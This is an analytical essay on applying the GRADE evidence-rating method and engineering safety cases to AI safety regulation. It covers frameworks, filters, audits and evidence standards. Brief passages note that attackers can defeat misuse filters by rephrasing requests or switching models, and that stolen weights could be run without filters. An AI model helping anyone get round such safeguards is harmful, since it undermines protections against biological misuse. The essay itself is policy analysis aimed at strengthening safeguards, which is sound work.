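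The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of the method. One risk is that a company adapting GRADE to assess its own framework could choose whichever starting level gave the better result. Regulators who borrow the method should fix the starting levels before anyone rates the evidence.

### When every measure rates very low

Suppose a regulator can afford only one of three measures: surprise audits of safeguards, mandatory filters, or a duty to publish a framework. If the evidence that each one prevents mass-casualty attacks is rated very low certainty, GRADE doesn't help her choose.

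Part of the problem is that the scale has a lowest rating, so two measures that both start at low end up with the same rating even if one loses one level and the other loses five. The regulator could count the levels lost, but GRADE's handbook says that the system is not quantitative, and two reviewers can reasonably divide the same doubts among the domains differently. According to the handbook, GRADE's great merit is that it makes people's judgements explicit, not that it makes them reproducible. The regulator should therefore pay more attention to the reasons in the table than to the rating in the final column.

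She can also rate the evidence for each measure's more immediate effects. A randomized trial could provide high-certainty evidence that surprise audits find lapsed safeguards, or that filters reduce novices' success at laboratory tasks. A similar trial for a duty to publish is harder to imagine. She would still have to argue that finding lapsed safeguards prevents attacks, but she would know which parts of her argument had good evidence and which were guesses.

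Knowledge of how something works also has little effect on a GRADE rating. If a company destroys every copy of a model, nobody can use that model to plan an attack, and no trial is needed to show this. GRADE has no starting level for this kind of knowledge, although the knowledge can affect judgements about indirectness.

GRADE is right to treat arguments from mechanism with caution. In CAST, the standard example, doctors had a plausible account of how heart drugs would save lives, but the drugs killed people. An argument from mechanism is most reliable when it has few steps and nobody can adapt to the measure. Destroying a model meets both conditions, but a filter fails the second because attackers can rephrase their requests or switch to another model. Mechanism is more useful for showing that a measure can't work. For example, a filter that is switched off blocks nothing, however good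 its trial results were.

The evidence also goes out of date much faster than in medicine. A drug doesn't change after its trial, but the laboratory trial of novices tested models that are already several generations old. GRADE can treat this as indirectness and lower the rating, but a rating that is already very low can't fall further, so a reader wouldn't notice the evidence getting worse. The assessor should record which models a rating covers and withdraw it when the company replaces them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings.

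### What public health officials found

People who write public health guidelines have already faced similar problems. They often have to judge measures that nobody has tested in a randomized trial, and a method that initially rates evidence from other studies as low certainty can make sensible policies look poorly supported.

GRADE's developers reply that studies without randomization can supplement trials, follow them or replace them (*GRADE Guidance 24*, 2022). They add that assessors who use ROBINS-I start every study at a high rating, so they must explain each deduction instead of marking down a whole category in advance. They also say that evidence without trials can still get a good rating if the effect is large. For example, studies found that babies who slept on their fronts had about four times the odds of sudden infant death. After campaigns encouraged parents to put babies on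 their backs, deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries.

This reply is convincing for research on infant sleep but doesn't help much with AI frameworks. Sudden infant deaths were common enough to count, and the effect was too large for confounding to explain easily. If a framework reduces a small yearly risk by a fifth, an observational study is unlikely to find such a clear effect.

GRADE usefully separates rating the evidence from deciding what to do. The evidence determines the certainty rating, and a panel then decides how strongly to recommend the measure. The panel considers the size of the benefits and harms, how much people value each outcome, and often cost, fairness and practicality. A strong recommendation means nearly all well-informed people would choose the same option. A weak or conditional one means most would but a substantial minority would not, as *How to recognize a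 trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains.

Weak evidence should normally lead to a conditional recommendation, because it is hard to be sure that the benefits outweigh the harms when neither is well known. The overall certainty is that of the critical outcome with the least certain evidence, so the panel can't justify a strong recommendation by citing its best-studied outcome.

*Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes how a group writing guidance on meningococcal disease made four strong recommendations, one of them on a question where the evidence was very low quality. The GRADE guidance available at the time gave no objective method for balancing benefits, harms, values and costs, so the whole group had to agree on the balance, with advice from two patients' groups.

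### Five exceptions

GRADE recognizes five situations in which a panel can justify a strong recommendation despite weak evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of each.

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening condition, uncertain benefit | A fungal infection that has spread through the body | Use the more toxic drug, which may save lives |
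| Uncertain benefit, well-established harm | Anesthetic injected behind the eye for cataract surgery | Avoid it and numb the surface instead |
| Benefits seem equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | A lymphoma linked to stomach bacteria | Use antibiotics rather than surgery or radiation |
| Benefits are known to be similar, one option may be riskier or costlier | Hormones for a slightly underactive thyroid | Don't prescribe them |
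| Uncertain benefit, possible catastrophic harm | Two kinds of anti-clotting drug together for chronic artery disease | Use only one |

The exception for catastrophic harm seems to fit AI, but it supports a strong recommendation against releasing a dangerous model, not one in favor of writing a framework. In the medical example, the panel recommends against the treatment because the treatment itself might cause the catastrophe.

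The exception also requires the benefit to be uncertain. Many benefits of AI models are well established, so the exception doesn't easily justify withholding a whole model. It applies better to withholding a single ability, such as helping anonymous novices make a pathogen, which benefits hardly anyone and could do enormous harm. A regulator could therefore strongly recommend blocking that help without waiting for better evidence.

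The exception for life-threatening conditions could support requiring frameworks, but only if one accepts that society is already in serious danger. The patient with the fungal infection has a diagnosed illness, whereas experts disagree about whether AI poses a comparable threat. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of a major man-made epidemic at only 0.3%.

Guideline panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence when none of these five conditions holds. Yao and colleagues found 354 strong recommendations based on weak evidence in American guidelines on heart disease and cancer, and only 66 (19%) met one of the conditions. Recommendations that relied on expert consensus had about 2.5 times the odds of meeting none. AI policy is at risk of the same mistake, because expert consensus is often the main basis available for recommendations.

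The conditions are also easy to satisfy in retrospect. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reviewed a set of national guidelines and found 78 strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence. The reviewers could fit about 70% of them into one of the five situations, most often the life-threatening one, but none of the guidelines had cited those situations. Regulators who want to use an exception should name it when they make the decision and explain how the facts meet its conditions.

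### Safety cases

GRADE was designed to rate the average effect of a treatment across many patients. An assessor may care more about whether one model is safe to release now. Engineers answer that kind of question with safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI's proposal for documentation before training runs draws on this practice.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence consists of facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. The writer divides a large claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence.

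For biological misuse, the main claim might be that releasing a model doesn't raise the risk of a mass-casualty attack by an unacceptable amount. It could rest on four smaller claims:

- the company's tests would have revealed any dangerous ability
- the filters stop novices from using that ability
- the company would notice and ban someone who kept trying
- nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters

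This argument can include some of the evidence that GRADE handles badly, such as knowledge of mechanism and tests of the exact model being judged. The company can also see which claims depended on the old version when it updates the model.

A detailed argument can be weaker than it looks. If an argument depends on four independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Backup measures can help. If either of two filters would stop an attack and each fails 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time, provided their failures are independent. They may not be, because one clever trick might defeat both filters.

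Lee and colleagues explain why the method fits AI less well than aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and know how its parts behave, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. There may be no agreed correct answer to test against, so the argument is often that the model is no worse than an existing system. A company may also change its model without the consent of businesses that build on it.

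To address this, they suggest updating the safety case continuously, having a government body or accredited third party check it, and keeping approved versions in a registry. They apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. This shows that people can write a safety case for an AI system, but not that the safety case prevents harm.

It is hard to tell from the record of other industries whether safety cases prevent harm, because industries that require them usually also have inspectors, strict standards and experienced engineers. In one well-known failure, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work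 had become a paperwork exercise.

An AI company has an even stronger motive to reach a favorable conclusion, because it wants to sell the model. Under GRADE, the evidence that safety cases reduce harm would probably rate very low, like the evidence for frameworks.

Researchers could at least test whether safety cases help people find mistakes. They could take a model with known flaws in its safeguards and write two documents from the same facts, one a safety case and the other an ordinary risk report. They would then randomly assign each reviewer one document and count the flaws each group found. If the safety case made reviewers more confident without helping them find more flaws, regulators should not require safety cases.

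### How much evidence a policy needs

Researchers also disagree about how good the evidence should be before a government acts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that other fields have better ways of deciding which evidence is credible, such as GRADE in public health. The leading international report on AI safety instead relies on its expert authors to choose good sources.

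Bommasani is mainly concerned that AI researchers have no established process for reaching agreement. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to create one modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel's authors meet repeatedly to discuss disagreements instead of voting. They use standard phrases for ranges of probability and record dissent when they can't agree. This would suit AI better than GRADE in one respect, because policymakers would learn how likely the experts think something is as well as how good the evidence is. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have a direct interest in its conclusions. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

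In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that demands for evidence can become a reason to do nothing. They are responding partly to a 2024 article in which Bommasani and sixteen others argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if governments pursue "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047.

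Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. They add that new kinds of disaster leave no evidence beforehand. For example, the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Their other main argument is that industries have used calls for more research to delay rules. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries both did so long after there was good reason to act.

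They also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. A 2025 version of the group's argument lists such ties. A conflict of interest is a reason to read an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues' best point is their distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, such as releasing a certain model, while process rules cover how it works, for example by requiring it to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, which produce the missing evidence and cost much less. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports.

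The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A duty to report incidents isn't a highly committal policy, so the 2024 article's standard wouldn't necessarily block it. Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors have since called for governments to require more disclosure from large AI companies and to protect good-faith outside researchers from legal action. Both measures would also produce evidence.

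Casper and colleagues are probably too optimistic about how well process rules produce evidence. New York City's law on hiring algorithms produced few audits that outsiders could find, and California's reporting duty did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A process rule deserves support as a source of evidence only if it covers the right events and someone outside the company can use the results.

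Laws that require companies to publish and follow their own frameworks combine a process rule with one that can be substantive, because following a framework may mean holding back a model. A legislature could therefore reasonably demand little evidence before requiring publication and more before setting the thresholds itself.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what a rule costs and how bad the harm could be. Suppose a framework cuts the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 2 in 10,000, as in the earlier invented example. The expected saving is $20 million a year. If there is a 50% chance that the framework does nothing, the expected saving falls to $10 million, so the framework would still be worth having if it cost $5 million.

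A rule that delayed a major model at a cost of $5 billion would have to cut the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by five percentage points to break even. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, a cut of 0.05 percentage points would be enough. People who accept the same evidence can therefore disagree about the rule if they have different views of how large a catastrophe AI could cause.
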